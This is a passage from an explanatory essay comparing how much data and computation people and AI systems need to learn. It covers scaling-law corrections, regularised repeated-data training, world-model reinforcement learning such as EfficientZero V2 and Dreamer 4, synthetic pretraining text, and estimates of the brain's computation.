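The form of the equation may be wrong as well. Because the Chinchilla formula adds separate terms for size and data, an extra billion tokens lowers the loss by the same amount in a small model as in a large one. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, checked this on two large sets of training runs. They found that larger models gain more from extra data, and that the Chinchilla formula is off by several per cent where size and data are most out of proportion. They propose raising the sum of the two terms to a power, here called m:

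L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^m

When m is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On their own set of runs, the new version reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent for three models larger than any used in the fit. On the other set, the error for the largest models fell only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent.

This interaction makes data more useful to larger models, but it doesn't rescue the size hypothesis, because the power m drops out of the derivation. The best division of a budget still satisfies the same condition, and two models still have the same loss whenever the sums inside the brackets are equal. So the limit is still (1 + β/α)^(1/β), with newly fitted exponents.

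Those exponents would probably lower the limit. An interaction in the direction that Videau and colleagues found requires m to be below 1, so the exponents inside the brackets have to be larger to produce the same overall slope. If both doubled, for instance, the limit would fall from 8.5 to its square root, about 2.9. An older formula from Kaplan and colleagues has a strong interaction of this type and, taken at face value, gives a limit between two and three.

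So the known corrections don't help much, but they all come from models trained on each token about once. Someone with 200 million tokens and unlimited computation would train a model differently.

### Making the most of 200 million tokens

The simplest method is to repeat the text. In 2023, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes are nearly as good as the same amount of fresh text, and that further passes add less and less. Later work often starts from this result, as *q0* and *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* do. But with enough passes, the network begins to overfit, which means it learns accidental details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text.

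Kim and colleagues found that too many passes over the same data caused overfitting when they limited themselves to 200 million tokens of web text, the same number as in Patel's estimate. This conflicts with the curve that Muennighoff's group fitted, on which the loss keeps falling with every pass, but that group had removed most of the overfitted runs before fitting it. Larger networks also overfitted. Under the usual training method, a network with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, so making a model larger without changing how it trains can hurt performance when data are scarce.

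The remedy was much stronger regularisation, a general name for methods that discourage overfitting. Kim and colleagues used weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly towards zero at each step, so that a parameter stays large only if the data keep pushing it up. Their larger networks needed about 30 times the usual amount. With this change, larger networks were always better, and the loss followed

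L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

where N is in billions. On this curve, a network with 1.4 billion parameters is already within 0.035 of the loss that an infinitely large one would reach. Going from there to 10¹⁴ parameters would gain almost nothing. The curve rests on only four sizes of network, so nobody should trust it all the way to the size of the brain. Still, it is the most direct evidence available on how much size can do with a person's share of text, and it is bad for the hypothesis.

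An ensemble of three networks, with 300 million parameters each, beat the 3.43 that a single infinitely large network would reach. One theory is that each network tends to rely on only some of the useful patterns in the data, and different networks pick up different ones. In line with this, the networks that worked best in a large ensemble were slightly overfitted on their own. They were trained with more passes over the data and less weight decay than the best single network.

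| Method, on 200 million tokens | Lowest loss | Data saved by models actually trained | Data saved at unlimited size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual training, well tuned | 3.75 | – | – |
| Strong weight decay | 3.43 (extrapolated) | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Strong weight decay and ensembles | 3.17 (extrapolated) | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The usual method in the top row already repeats its text. If we count those repeats as worth about four times the data, in line with Muennighoff's result, the best method would need roughly 20 times less text than training in a single pass. That is tiny beside the 28,000-fold or larger gap in total text, but close to the 12- to 25-fold gap between Patel's figure and the text that networks need before they form induction heads, the circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in a prompt. It would be very interesting to know whether a well-regularised ensemble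 could form induction heads from 200 million tokens. Kim and colleagues tested their ensembles on simple benchmarks of science and everyday physical knowledge, which don't measure this.

These savings require a lot of computation. The best ensemble that Kim and colleagues trained had five networks with 1.4 billion parameters each. If each network made 16 passes over its training text, as their rule for ensembles suggests, training took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The same computation could train one network of about a billion parameters on 21 billion fresh tokens, over a hundred times as much text as the ensemble used.

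The finished model doesn't have to be large, though. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight networks generate text, then trained a single 300-million-parameter network on a mixture of this text and the original. Its loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best network of the same size trained only on the original text. A small network can therefore hold most of what the ensemble learned, so the extra parameters and computation were useful mainly for finding a good solution rather than for storing more knowledge.

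Later work has refined these methods but left the conclusions much the same. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, add a penalty for overfitting to the scaling formula. Under their formula, after a certain number of passes over the data, any further computation is better spent on a larger model. Strong weight decay reduces the penalty by about 70 per cent, which helps explain why Kim and colleagues needed so much weight decay.

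*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) shows that results also depend on the batch size, the amount of text a network processes before each change to its parameters. Cutting the text into different stretches on every pass helps too. The experiments covered models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and up to 3 billion tokens, so they don't come near the size of the brain either. The settings that work best when computation is unlimited can require so many steps that training takes far too long, and adding chips helps little because each step depends on the one before.

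*q0* tries to build an ensemble with less compute. The learning rate (the size of each change to the parameters) repeatedly rises and falls during training, and weight decay moves in the opposite direction. Each cycle pushes the network away from its current solution and then lets it settle into another. The program saves these solutions as members of the ensemble and gives more weight to the combinations that predict new text best.

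### Gwern's proposal

In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, Gwern Branwen thinks an extremely large network could reach a different kind of solution, one that generalises as people do, if trained in the right way. This differs from the ordinary view, in which a larger network learns a little more from each token.

On this account, ordinary training takes a network to the nearest solution that works, usually a mixture of memorised examples and shallow statistical patterns that does well on common questions and fails on unusual ones. A solution that captures the underlying rule also exists, but reaching it means changing the parameters much more. Extra parameters should provide smoother routes to it, and a high learning rate should throw the network out of the poor solutions along the way, which is the "catapulting" in the title.

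The main evidence comes from an effect called grokking. In small experiments, researchers train a network on simple arithmetic until it has memorised every training example. It still fails on new problems at that point, but if training continues for long enough, it sometimes begins to solve them because it has replaced the memorised answers with a general method. Weight decay, which penalises large parameters, makes this more likely because memorising many separate answers tends to require large parameters.

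Branwen proposes getting the same effect in a language model by using a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, and possibly more than 100 trillion. It would have many narrow layers and train on about 100 million words chosen for quality and variety, with a learning rate that rises and falls in cycles. For most of the training, the model would look like a failure, with sudden jumps in its loss and little progress on new problems. Then many abilities would appear at about the same time.

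The figure of 100 trillion comes partly from a theory about adversarial examples, images altered so slightly that people barely notice but a network misclassifies them. The theory suggests that image networks need at least a hundred times more parameters to resist such changes, and Branwen applies a similar factor to language models.

The proposal would also explain some human weaknesses. A large language model can often recite a page after training on it once, while people forget most of what they read. If size simply helped a learner absorb more from each example, we would expect people, with their enormous brains, to be very good at remembering what they read. Branwen suggests that forgetting is part of what lets people find general rules. Under the proposal, children's sudden spurts of development would correspond to the cycles of the learning rate. These comparisons are appealing, but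 other theories could explain the same facts.

It is unclear whether the method would save computation, as Branwen hopes. A hundred million words is about 133 million tokens, so one pass with 10¹⁴ parameters would take 8 × 10²² FLOP, and a hundred passes would take 8 × 10²⁴, which a large company could afford. But grokking can take a very long time even in tiny networks, and Branwen accepts that producing it in a language model by ordinary means would take an infeasible amount of computation. The proposal therefore depends on high learning rates making grokking much faster. Training would also need many sequential steps, the same obstacle that *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* describes.

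The results on 200 million tokens support part of the idea by showing that very large networks need much stronger regularisation than developers normally use. The nearly flat curve beyond 1.4 billion parameters counts against it, but not decisively. Kim and colleagues measured average loss on ordinary text, where Branwen expects a model that memorises well to look better than it is. They also relied on weight decay, which he suspects doesn't move a network far enough to reach a different solution.

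*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* therefore suggests testing the method on problems where memorising doesn't help. In arithmetic, researchers would set aside the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems, or problems with longer numbers than those in the training data. They would train models of several sizes with ordinary and catapulting schedules, and compare how quickly each group improves on the hard problems. The main test is whether the catapulted models have a steeper exponent, because they would then eventually overtake the others even if they started out behind. Researchers could then look inside a successful network to see if it carries out an arithmetic procedure.

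A test with images would need even less compute, and researchers could run it on a single GPU. Branwen argues that a small image network might also resist adversarial examples if catapulting led it to the right solution, and that no rival theory predicts this from an unusual learning-rate schedule alone. A clear success would be a good reason to attempt the much larger experiment, but a failure would be harder to interpret because the small network might have had too few parameters.

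## Saving data by computing more on each observation

Enlarging a network raises N in the formula C = 6NDk. A learner can also raise k, the computation it does on each piece of real data. Repeating a text and training ensembles are simple ways to do this. A more powerful way is to learn how the world behaves and then practise in a simulation of it.

### How a few real moves become many lessons

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and adjusts its policy, the rule for choosing actions, based on the rewards that follow. Rewards can be very rare. An experienced player of the building game Minecraft takes about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to find one diamond. A world model, which predicts what will happen next, gets a training signal from every action because the program can compare each prediction with what happened.

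Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, describe a system that learns this way. It cycles through four steps:

1. Learn to predict. One network compresses each image into a list of numbers called the state. Another takes a state and a possible action, and predicts the next state and the reward. Training compares five predictions in a row with what really happened.
2. Imagine outcomes. Before a move, the program picks a few candidate actions, simulates what would follow each one, and gives more simulations to the candidates that look best. In Atari video games it compares eight samples of possible actions and simulates 16 moves in total.
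3. Update the policy. The search usually finds a better action than the policy would have chosen alone. Training shifts the policy towards the search's choice, so the next search starts from better candidates.
4. Replay old experience. The program stores its real moves. When it trains on an old one, it searches again with the current world model and policy, so a moment from the first minutes of play can provide a better lesson later.

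The last step also corrects the program's estimates of how much future reward a state is worth. An old recording shows the rewards that followed under an earlier, worse policy, so it can make a good position look bad. EfficientZero V2 instead averages over simulated futures. For a simulation that looks H moves ahead, the estimate is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1) r_(H−1) + γ^H V

Each r is a predicted reward, V is the estimated value of the state where the simulation stops, and γ is 0.997, which makes later rewards count slightly less. If the predicted rewards are 0, 0 and 1, and V is 2, the estimate is 0.994 + 0.991 × 2, or about 2.98.

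A bad world model makes these estimates bad, so the program uses real rewards during its first 40,000 training steps, and always uses them for its most recent moves. When Wang and colleagues used real rewards throughout, the score fell from 61,810 to 26,023 on the game Asterix and from 16,058 to 9,463 on Q*bert.

This takes a lot of computation for each real move. The program makes one training update per move, using 256 stored moments, and simulates 16 moves for each moment. That is 4,096 simulated moves for every real one, or about 400 million over 100,000 real moves. The total is several times higher if the program also runs the search at each of the five steps that follow a stored moment.

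### Two hours of Atari

Atari 100k is a standard test of learning from little data. It has 26 games and allows 100,000 moves in each, about two hours of play. Researchers put the scores on a common scale:

normalised score = (program − random play) ÷ (human − random play)

Random play therefore scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. EfficientZero V2 has a reported mean of 2.43 and a median of 1.29. The scores listed for the separate games give a slightly different mean, 2.68, and median, 1.23. EfficientZero V2 beat the human score in 15 games and fell short in 11.

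| Game | Random play | Human | EfficientZero V2 | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 400.1 | 13.8 |
| Demon Attack | 152 | 1,971 | 22,774 | 12.4 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | 20.8 | 1.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 2,251 | 0.29 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 1,974 | 0.05 |
| Private Eye | 25 | 69,571 | 100 | 0.001 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0 | 0 |

The mean overstates the program's overall performance, because five of the 26 games account for two thirds of the total. Breakout gives points for every brick and rewards fast, precise reactions. In Private Eye, the player has to search a city for clues, and rewards are rare. Knoche attributes the program's losses to games like this, where people already have useful ideas about what to look for.

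A world model also has trouble simulating a reward that the program has never found, so extra computation can multiply useful experience only once the program has some. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only on reaching the other side. EfficientZero V2 did no better than random play at this game, although several programs with much lower averages across games scored above 20.

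The computation was still modest by the standards of language models. Wang and colleagues report that their network for a simulated walking robot had 1.3 million parameters and took 2.7 hours to train per 100,000 steps on a server with eight gaming GPUs. If each GPU had a typical peak speed of about 3.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per second, the eight together could have performed at most about 2.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in that time.

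### Diamonds from recorded play

Minecraft is a harder test because each game takes place in a new, randomly generated world. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) describes DreamerV3, which learned to find diamonds without human examples. This took up to 100 million steps of live play, or about 1,400 hours.

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained a system without live play. The system, Dreamer 4, learned only from 2,541 hours of recordings by paid players. It first learned to predict the video, then the players' actions and rewards. Finally, it practised inside the world model by starting from a recorded moment, choosing actions, generating the video that would follow, scoring the result with its learned reward predictor and adjusting its policy.

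The researchers then tested Dreamer 4 in 1,000 real games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 per cent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 per cent, and it found diamonds in 0.7 per cent, or about seven games. This is impressive for a program that had never played the real game, but far worse than an experienced player, who finds a diamond in 20 minutes. The researchers also gave the program its intermediate goals, one after another.

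Hafner and colleagues stress that Dreamer 4 did much better than VPT, an earlier OpenAI system, with 100 times less data. VPT had learned from 270,000 hours of online video, with another program guessing which keys the players had pressed. But a simpler program that only imitated the paid players, trained on part of the same recordings as Dreamer 4, also beat VPT, so some of the saving must come from accurate records of the players' actions and newer imitation methods rather than the world model.

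The comparison with an agent built on Gemma 3, a pretrained vision-language model from Google, is a fairer measure of what the world model adds. That agent imitated the same players and had far more pretraining, but it made an iron pickaxe in only 11 per cent of games.

The world model can also learn mostly from video without any record of the players' actions. When Hafner and colleagues supplied the actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, it predicted the effects of actions 85 to 100 per cent as well as when it had the actions for every hour, depending on the measure. This matters because the internet has an enormous amount of video, but hardly any of it comes with a record of actions.

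Dreamer 4 probably didn't use a hundred times as much computation as VPT to learn from a hundredth of the data. It has two billion parameters, and Hafner and colleagues trained their models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips. The runs in which they compared designs lasted 48 hours, long enough for that many chips to perform between 2 × 10²² and 8 × 10²² FLOP at peak speed. OpenAI reported that VPT's main network took about nine days to train on 720 V100 GPUs, which could perform up to 7 × 10²² FLOP in that time. Dreamer 4's final training may have taken longer than 48 hours, but to use a hundred times as much computation as VPT, it would have had to occupy 1,024 chips for nearly six months.

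Each imagined hour takes a lot of computation, however. One H100 data-centre chip generates about 21 frames of simulated Minecraft per second, and the real game runs at 20, so an hour of imagined play takes the chip almost an hour. An ordinary home computer can run the real game. Imagined practice is more worthwhile for robots, because real practice is slow and a half-trained robot can break things.

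This is one reason language models have not had much training of this kind. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer. As a commenter on Knoche's essay pointed out, running a short program usually takes less computation and is more accurate than having a giant network predict what the program would do. World models should become more useful for language models on tasks where real feedback is slow or expensive.

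### Writing new text from old text

A language model can also generate some of its own training data. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that documents are often related, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately and makes little use of these connections.

One method first searches the training text for pairs of similar documents, then trains a model, the synthesiser, to write one document of a pair when given the other. The synthesiser then writes new documents related to ordinary ones from the collection, and developers mix these into the pretraining text. For example, given a forum post about coffee houses in San Diego, it wrote an essay about espresso machines. To write a related document, the synthesiser has to infer what the two documents have in common, so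 the new text may make that common idea easier to learn.

In the smaller of two experiments, Yang and colleagues trained three versions of a three-billion-parameter model, each on 200 billion tokens. The first was trained on 10 billion tokens of real text repeated 20 times. The second was trained on the same text repeated 12.5 times, plus 75 billion synthetic tokens. The third was trained on 200 billion tokens of real text without repetition. Average accuracy on question-answering tests was 47.7 per cent with repetition alone, 50.0 with synthetic text and 53.2 with all the real text. The synthetic text therefore provided 42 per cent of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text.

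Yang and colleagues note that test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If so, the synthetic text had the same effect as multiplying the data by 20^0.42, or about 3.5, rather than by 42 per cent of 20.

The larger experiment used 50 billion real tokens and a trillion tokens of training. The synthetic text provided 48 per cent of the possible improvement in accuracy. But Yang and colleagues did not have enough real text, so their comparison model had only about 10 times as much as the others, and the same calculation gives a factor of about 3. For predicting ordinary web text, the synthetic text provided only a sixth of the possible gain in perplexity, compared with half in the smaller experiment. The benefit may therefore shrink as real text becomes more plentiful.

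All the versions trained on the same number of tokens, but this leaves out the computation used to generate the synthetic text. By the usual formula, the final training in the smaller experiment took 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP. Generating 75 billion tokens takes one forward pass per token, at 2 FLOP per parameter, which adds 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or an eighth. The synthesiser also starts from a model already pretrained on the same documents. If that earlier run was as long as the final one, the total more than doubles. The method therefore reduces the data needed by a factor of about 3.5, but it increases the computation by at least an eighth and possibly by more than a factor of two.

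### Practising on patterns that mean nothing

In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) make the clearest claim to save both data and computation. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that update together at each step, each according to the state of its neighbours. Lee and colleagues used 12-by-12 grids with ten possible states per cell, and a tiny neural network with random parameters as the update rule. They turned each two-by-two block of cells into a token and trained a language model to predict the next token. This short phase, called pre-pretraining, came before the model saw any language.

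Every sequence follows a different rule, so memorising one doesn't help with the next. The model has to work out the rule from the earlier part of the sequence and then apply it. Lee and colleagues hoped that this ability to infer rules would also help with text. To remove sequences that were too predictable, they compressed each one with gzip, a common file-compression program, and kept only those that shrank by less than half.

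A model with three billion parameters learned from web text about 1.6 times faster after first training on 164 million tokens of such patterns. It needed roughly 61 billion tokens, including the patterns, to reach the perplexity that an ordinary model reached after 98 billion. The size of the model didn't change, so training computation fell by the same factor. In other experiments the speed-up was between 1.3 and 1.6 times. This would save both data and computation, although the saving would be small compared with the gap in data efficiency between people and models.

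But the gain may have come from a weak baseline. The method's advantage disappeared when Stern and colleagues reduced the typical size of the random numbers that represent tokens at the start of training, from 1 to 0.02. That change alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0 per cent, more than the automata had.

They also found that the model quickly lost its skill at predicting the automata once it began training on language. Mixing the patterns in throughout training preserved the skill but did not significantly improve the model's predictions of ordinary text. Neither measurement shows a lasting benefit from the patterns, though there may be one.

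Lee and colleagues also found, surprisingly, that training first on their patterns helped more than training first on ten times as much ordinary text. But the optimiser (the part of the training program that decides how to change the parameters) lost its accumulated information between the phases. Stern and colleagues found that this reset makes the version with ordinary text worse, so the comparison may have been unfair.

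The evidence against the method is also incomplete. Lee and colleagues saw the largest speed-up in a run of about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly seven times the computation of Stern and colleagues' largest run, so nobody can yet rule out a benefit at that scale. But the benefit vanished in smaller models with better starting parameters, so supporters of the method now have to show that the benefit survives the same change in larger models.

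### Whether imagined practice should count

Byrnes would count all 40 million of AlphaZero's games against itself as experience, even if all but 100 had taken place inside a world model. He accepts that an engineer with little data and plenty of computation should welcome anything that reduces the number of real games. But he considers these techniques mostly irrelevant to comparing people with machines, because people don't practise that way. Someone who replays a chess game in their head, or relives what happened yesterday, is paying little attention to their surroundings, so he argues that rehearsal in people replaces new experience rather than adding to the total.

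A rough calculation supports him about chess. Twenty years contain about 420 million waking seconds, so a person would have to imagine a complete game every ten seconds, and do nothing else, to get through 40 million games. People therefore cannot be getting good at chess by playing as many games in their imagination as AlphaZero played in training.

Both ways of counting are reasonable. In C = 6NDk, the 100 real games belong in D and the 40 million imagined ones in k, and the computation includes both. We can count only the real games when measuring how much real experience a method needs, but we have to include the imagined ones when judging whether it is computationally efficient.

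### How much the brain replays

A weakness in Byrnes's argument about attention is that the brain also replays experience during sleep and brief pauses. Neuroscientists have studied this mainly in the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place. When the rat rests, these cells often fire again in the same order as when it ran a route.

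In 2009, Thomas Davidson, Fabian Kloosterman and Matthew Wilson recorded rats on a track about ten metres long and found that this replay moved along the route at about 8 metres per second, well over ten times a rat's usual running speed. Replay tends to happen during ripples, bursts of electrical activity that last roughly 50 to 120 milliseconds, and replay of longer routes continues across several ripples. Also in 2009, Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues found that rats learned a maze more slowly when the researchers disrupted ripples after training, which suggests that activity during ripples helps learning.

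The brain seems to reorder experiences when it replays them. In 2019, Yunzhe Liu and colleagues taught people a rule for ordering pictures, then showed them pictures in a scrambled order. When the people rested afterwards, magnetic recordings showed their brains replaying the pictures in the order given by the rule, at about 40 milliseconds per picture. This looks a little like the re-analysis in EfficientZero V2, where the program uses what it has since learned to get a better lesson from an old experience.

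The total amount looks small, however. Suppose, generously, that a sleeper has one replay of 100 milliseconds every second for eight hours, and that each runs at 20 times the original speed. The experience covered is

28,800 × 0.1 × 20 = 57,600 seconds

which is 16 hours. The hippocampus could then go through the whole waking day about once each night. EfficientZero V2 simulates thousands of moves for each real one. Even on generous assumptions, replay of this kind is closer to one extra pass over the data than to AlphaZero's self-play.

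The brain could replay some experiences more than others. If it spent the whole night on the five most important minutes of the day, it could go through them almost 200 times. Replay might therefore help a great deal with learning from rare events, such as a narrow escape, while adding very little to the total volume of experience.

A commenter on Knoche's essay suggested that people might also run many unconscious simulations, perhaps orders of magnitude faster than real life. Byrnes replied that he doesn't find this plausible. The idea is speculative for now because it would require much more simulation than known hippocampal replay can supply.

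### Planning in large steps

Rehearsal can skip individual movements, which researchers call temporal abstraction. Someone planning a trip to Paris thinks about taking a train and finding a hotel without imagining each footstep. The commenter who raised the idea of unconscious simulation considers temporal abstraction crucial to human planning and thinks large pretrained networks already use it to some extent.

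Abstraction can greatly reduce the computation needed for planning. Finding a diamond in Minecraft takes about 24,000 actions, but a player might plan it in ten stages, such as collecting wood, making a pickaxe and digging down. Imagining the ten stages takes 2,400 times fewer steps than imagining every action, so a person could compare hundreds of such plans in less time than it would take to simulate every action once.

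Planning in abstract stages is the best answer to Byrnes's point about time. A calculation based on complete games is a poor guide to a planner that can skip most of the moves. But the planner must already have learned which stages exist and roughly how each one turns out. Abstraction makes existing knowledge more useful, so it can't fully explain how people acquire knowledge from so little data.

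Current systems do this only in a limited way. The researchers supplied Dreamer 4's stages, and its world model still generated every frame. The commenter thinks the original EfficientZero came closest, though still not very close, because it predicts the total reward over several moves together. Language describes actions at every scale, from lifting a finger to changing careers, so a language model may be a good place to start. A general way to learn useful stages and plan with them could reduce both the real experience and the simulation that a system needs.

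### Do savings in data have to cost computation?

Knoche claims that most ways of closing the gap between people and machines will take more computation. Some methods do as well or better with less, so this can't be a law. On the tasks Wang and colleagues tested, EfficientZero V2's new search method did better with eight simulations than an older method did with 50. EfficientZero V2 also uses less computation than TD-MPC2, a rival system with almost the same average score on 20 robot-control tasks. On one of these tasks, TD-MPC2 needed about 770 times as many FLOP per decision. Hafner and colleagues made their world model generate video 27 times faster and at much higher quality, with every design trained for the same 48 hours.

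The history of Atari programs suggests an even larger joint gain. DQN, DeepMind's 2015 system, trained on 50 million moves and used 32 stored moments for every four moves, or 400 million in total. The original EfficientZero came close to DQN's performance with 500 times less data. Its successor, V2, uses 25.6 million stored moments, follows each for five steps, and simulates between 400 million and two billion moves, depending on where it searches. The networks differ in size, so these totals are only a rough guide to FLOP. Better algorithms cut the data 500-fold, and the extra computation per real move seems to have roughly cancelled that reduction, leaving total computation within perhaps a factor of ten of DQN's.

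But once a developer has tuned a fixed algorithm well, using less data does take more computation. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal of learning, is the extreme case. It gives some weight to every computer program that could have produced the data, and more weight to shorter ones. It can learn any computable pattern from little data unless the pattern is very complex, but it requires infinite computation. Commenters on Knoche's essay noted that practical approximations also seem to need a great deal of computation.

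However, Solomonoff induction has to handle every computable world, while people need to learn only the one they live in. A learner with suitable priors can ignore nearly all the alternatives without checking them. The enormous amount of computation Solomonoff induction requires is therefore weak evidence about how much is needed to learn as well as people do.

The way researchers look for data-saving methods may also make the trade-off between data and computation seem more general than it is. Atari 100k limits real moves and the Slowrun challenge limits text, but neither limits computation, so both reward methods that use more FLOP to get a better score. AI companies have mostly had plenty of text and a limited supply of chips, so they had little reason to look for ways to save data.

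Gains in both data and computational efficiency also tend to go unnoticed once they succeed. Stern and colleagues improved perplexity by 9.0 per cent by using smaller starting parameters, with no extra text or computation. Developers adopt such a change and it becomes part of the baseline that the next method has to beat, but nobody presents it as a method for saving data. As a result, the methods still labelled "data-efficient" are disproportionately those that need extra computation.

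Knoche's claim is therefore most convincing as a forecast about extending known methods. More replay, simulation and synthetic text will raise k, and the easy ways to offset that increase may run out. The claim is much weaker when applied to undiscovered algorithms, because the methods tried so far come from research that rarely rewarded saving both data and compute.

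## How much computation the brain's learning would need on chips

The argument for a joint gain depends on the brain learning with little computation. Because a brain doesn't work in FLOP, researchers can only estimate how many FLOP per second a computer would need to do what the brain does. Their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000 or more, so a lifetime of human learning could take far less computation than GPT-4's training or several times as much.

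### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, consulted more than 30 experts and compared several methods. The method he takes most seriously starts from spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another through synapses:

FLOP per second = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × FLOP per spike

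He uses a range for each quantity:

- Synapses: 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵.
- Spikes: 0.1 to 1 per second. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates assumed rates like that for the whole brain. But spikes use energy. One study that Carlsmith cites worked out from the cortex's energy supply that its neurons average 0.16 spikes per second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.
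- FLOP per spike: 1 to 100. A spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse, and a computer can copy that with one addition. The higher figure leaves room for complications, such as the way the effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, for which another researcher budgets 40 FLOP.

Multiplying the low ends gives 10¹³ FLOP per second, and multiplying the high ends gives 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thinks this range could plausibly cover learning as well as ordinary signalling. He thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not to be enough, and puts the chance that more than 10²¹ is needed below 10 per cent.

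The formula assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. If a computer had to update every synapse each millisecond, it would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, each of which might take several FLOP. Simulations that copy more of the brain's chemistry need even more. In an informal poll at a workshop on whole brain emulation, most participants expected to need a level of detail that takes between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP per second. But they were discussing how to copy a particular brain, which may be much harder than building something equally capable.

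Nobody has shown which details a working model of a brain can leave out. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet Carlsmith reports that no simulated worm behaves like a real one across a wide range of situations. This is a good reason to distrust any precise estimate of the computation needed to model a brain with 100 billion neurons.

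### Why Byrnes's estimate is lower

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's method and treats 10¹⁴ FLOP per second as a very conservative upper bound. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, because the higher figure seems to be based on all neurons having as many synapses as the cortex's large pyramidal cells. He also prefers a firing rate nearer 0.1 spikes per second, since the neurons that fire fastest are small and have fewer synapses. He is comfortable with one FLOP per spike.

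He would then divide by another large factor, "like maybe a factor of 100", which he says he isn't justifying. The idea is that simulating a machine takes far more work than doing the machine's job. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly in a few steps. Simulating every transistor of a pocket calculator as it multiplies them would take the laptop thousands of times longer.

Byrnes later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console released in 1990, ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who wanted to imitate it perfectly struggled to make his program run the games at full speed on a 3-gigahertz PC, a thousand times faster. But in the 1990s, people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using programs that skipped details the games rarely needed.

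These examples show that a factor of 100 or more is possible, but not that it is possible for the brain. The people who wrote the fast programs knew what the console was for and which details mattered, and neuroscientists mostly don't know this about the cortex. Until they do, estimates much lower than Byrnes's 10¹⁴ depend on analogy, whereas his follows from fairly ordinary choices within Carlsmith's ranges.

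### What it costs to imitate one neuron

The study by David Beniaguev and colleagues, whose networks needed several layers to imitate one simulated neuron, points the other way. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* puts the size of their seven-layer network at 9.2 million parameters. The network makes a prediction every millisecond, and each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the cost per neuron is

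9.2 million × 2 × 1,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second

For 100 billion neurons, that makes 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP per second, about 18,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range.

The network reproduced about 95 per cent of the variation in the simulated cell's voltage and predicted its spikes to the millisecond. But Beniaguev's group was not looking for the least computation that would suffice, and much smaller models do well on easier versions of the task. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* notes that performance had nearly levelled off with four layers. *Dendrites and Efficiency* describes a 2003 result in which a two-layer network, with one layer for the cell's branches and one for its body, could predict how a simulated pyramidal cell responds. According to Carlsmith, that network explained 94 per cent of the variation, compared with 82 per cent for a single layer.

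The older study predicted average firing rates, while Beniaguev's group predicted the timing of individual spikes. The brain may need precise timing for some tasks, such as locating a sound, but Carlsmith guesses that rates are often enough.

Even simpler "integrate-and-fire" models add up a neuron's inputs and produce a spike when the total crosses a threshold. They take between 5,000 and 13,000 FLOP per second per neuron, or around 10¹⁵ for the whole brain. A slightly richer model of this kind predicted 96 per cent of the spikes in a detailed simulation to within two milliseconds. However, many such tests feed current directly into the cell body, so they leave out any processing in the neuron's branches.

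As with Byrnes's transistor, much of a neuron's detail may be irrelevant to what it computes. One paper Byrnes cites suggests that the branches of pyramidal cells mostly compute simple combinations of AND and OR, which would need less than one FLOP per spike. He suspects the branches also do other things. A better test would be to put simplified neurons into a network that performs a real task and check whether the network still works, but nobody can yet say what the task is for most of the cortex.

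### Comparing parts of the brain with programs

Another way to estimate the brain's computation is to find a program that does the same job as one part of the brain, count the FLOP it uses, and scale up. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that matching the retina takes about 10⁹ calculations per second, and scaled this up to 10¹⁴ for the whole brain. In 2019, Eric Drexler compared systems for vision, speech and translation with the brain and concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough. Carlsmith gives such estimates less weight than those based on counting spikes, because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows everything that the visual cortex does. He treats the comparisons with visual cortex as weak evidence that his range isn't much too low.

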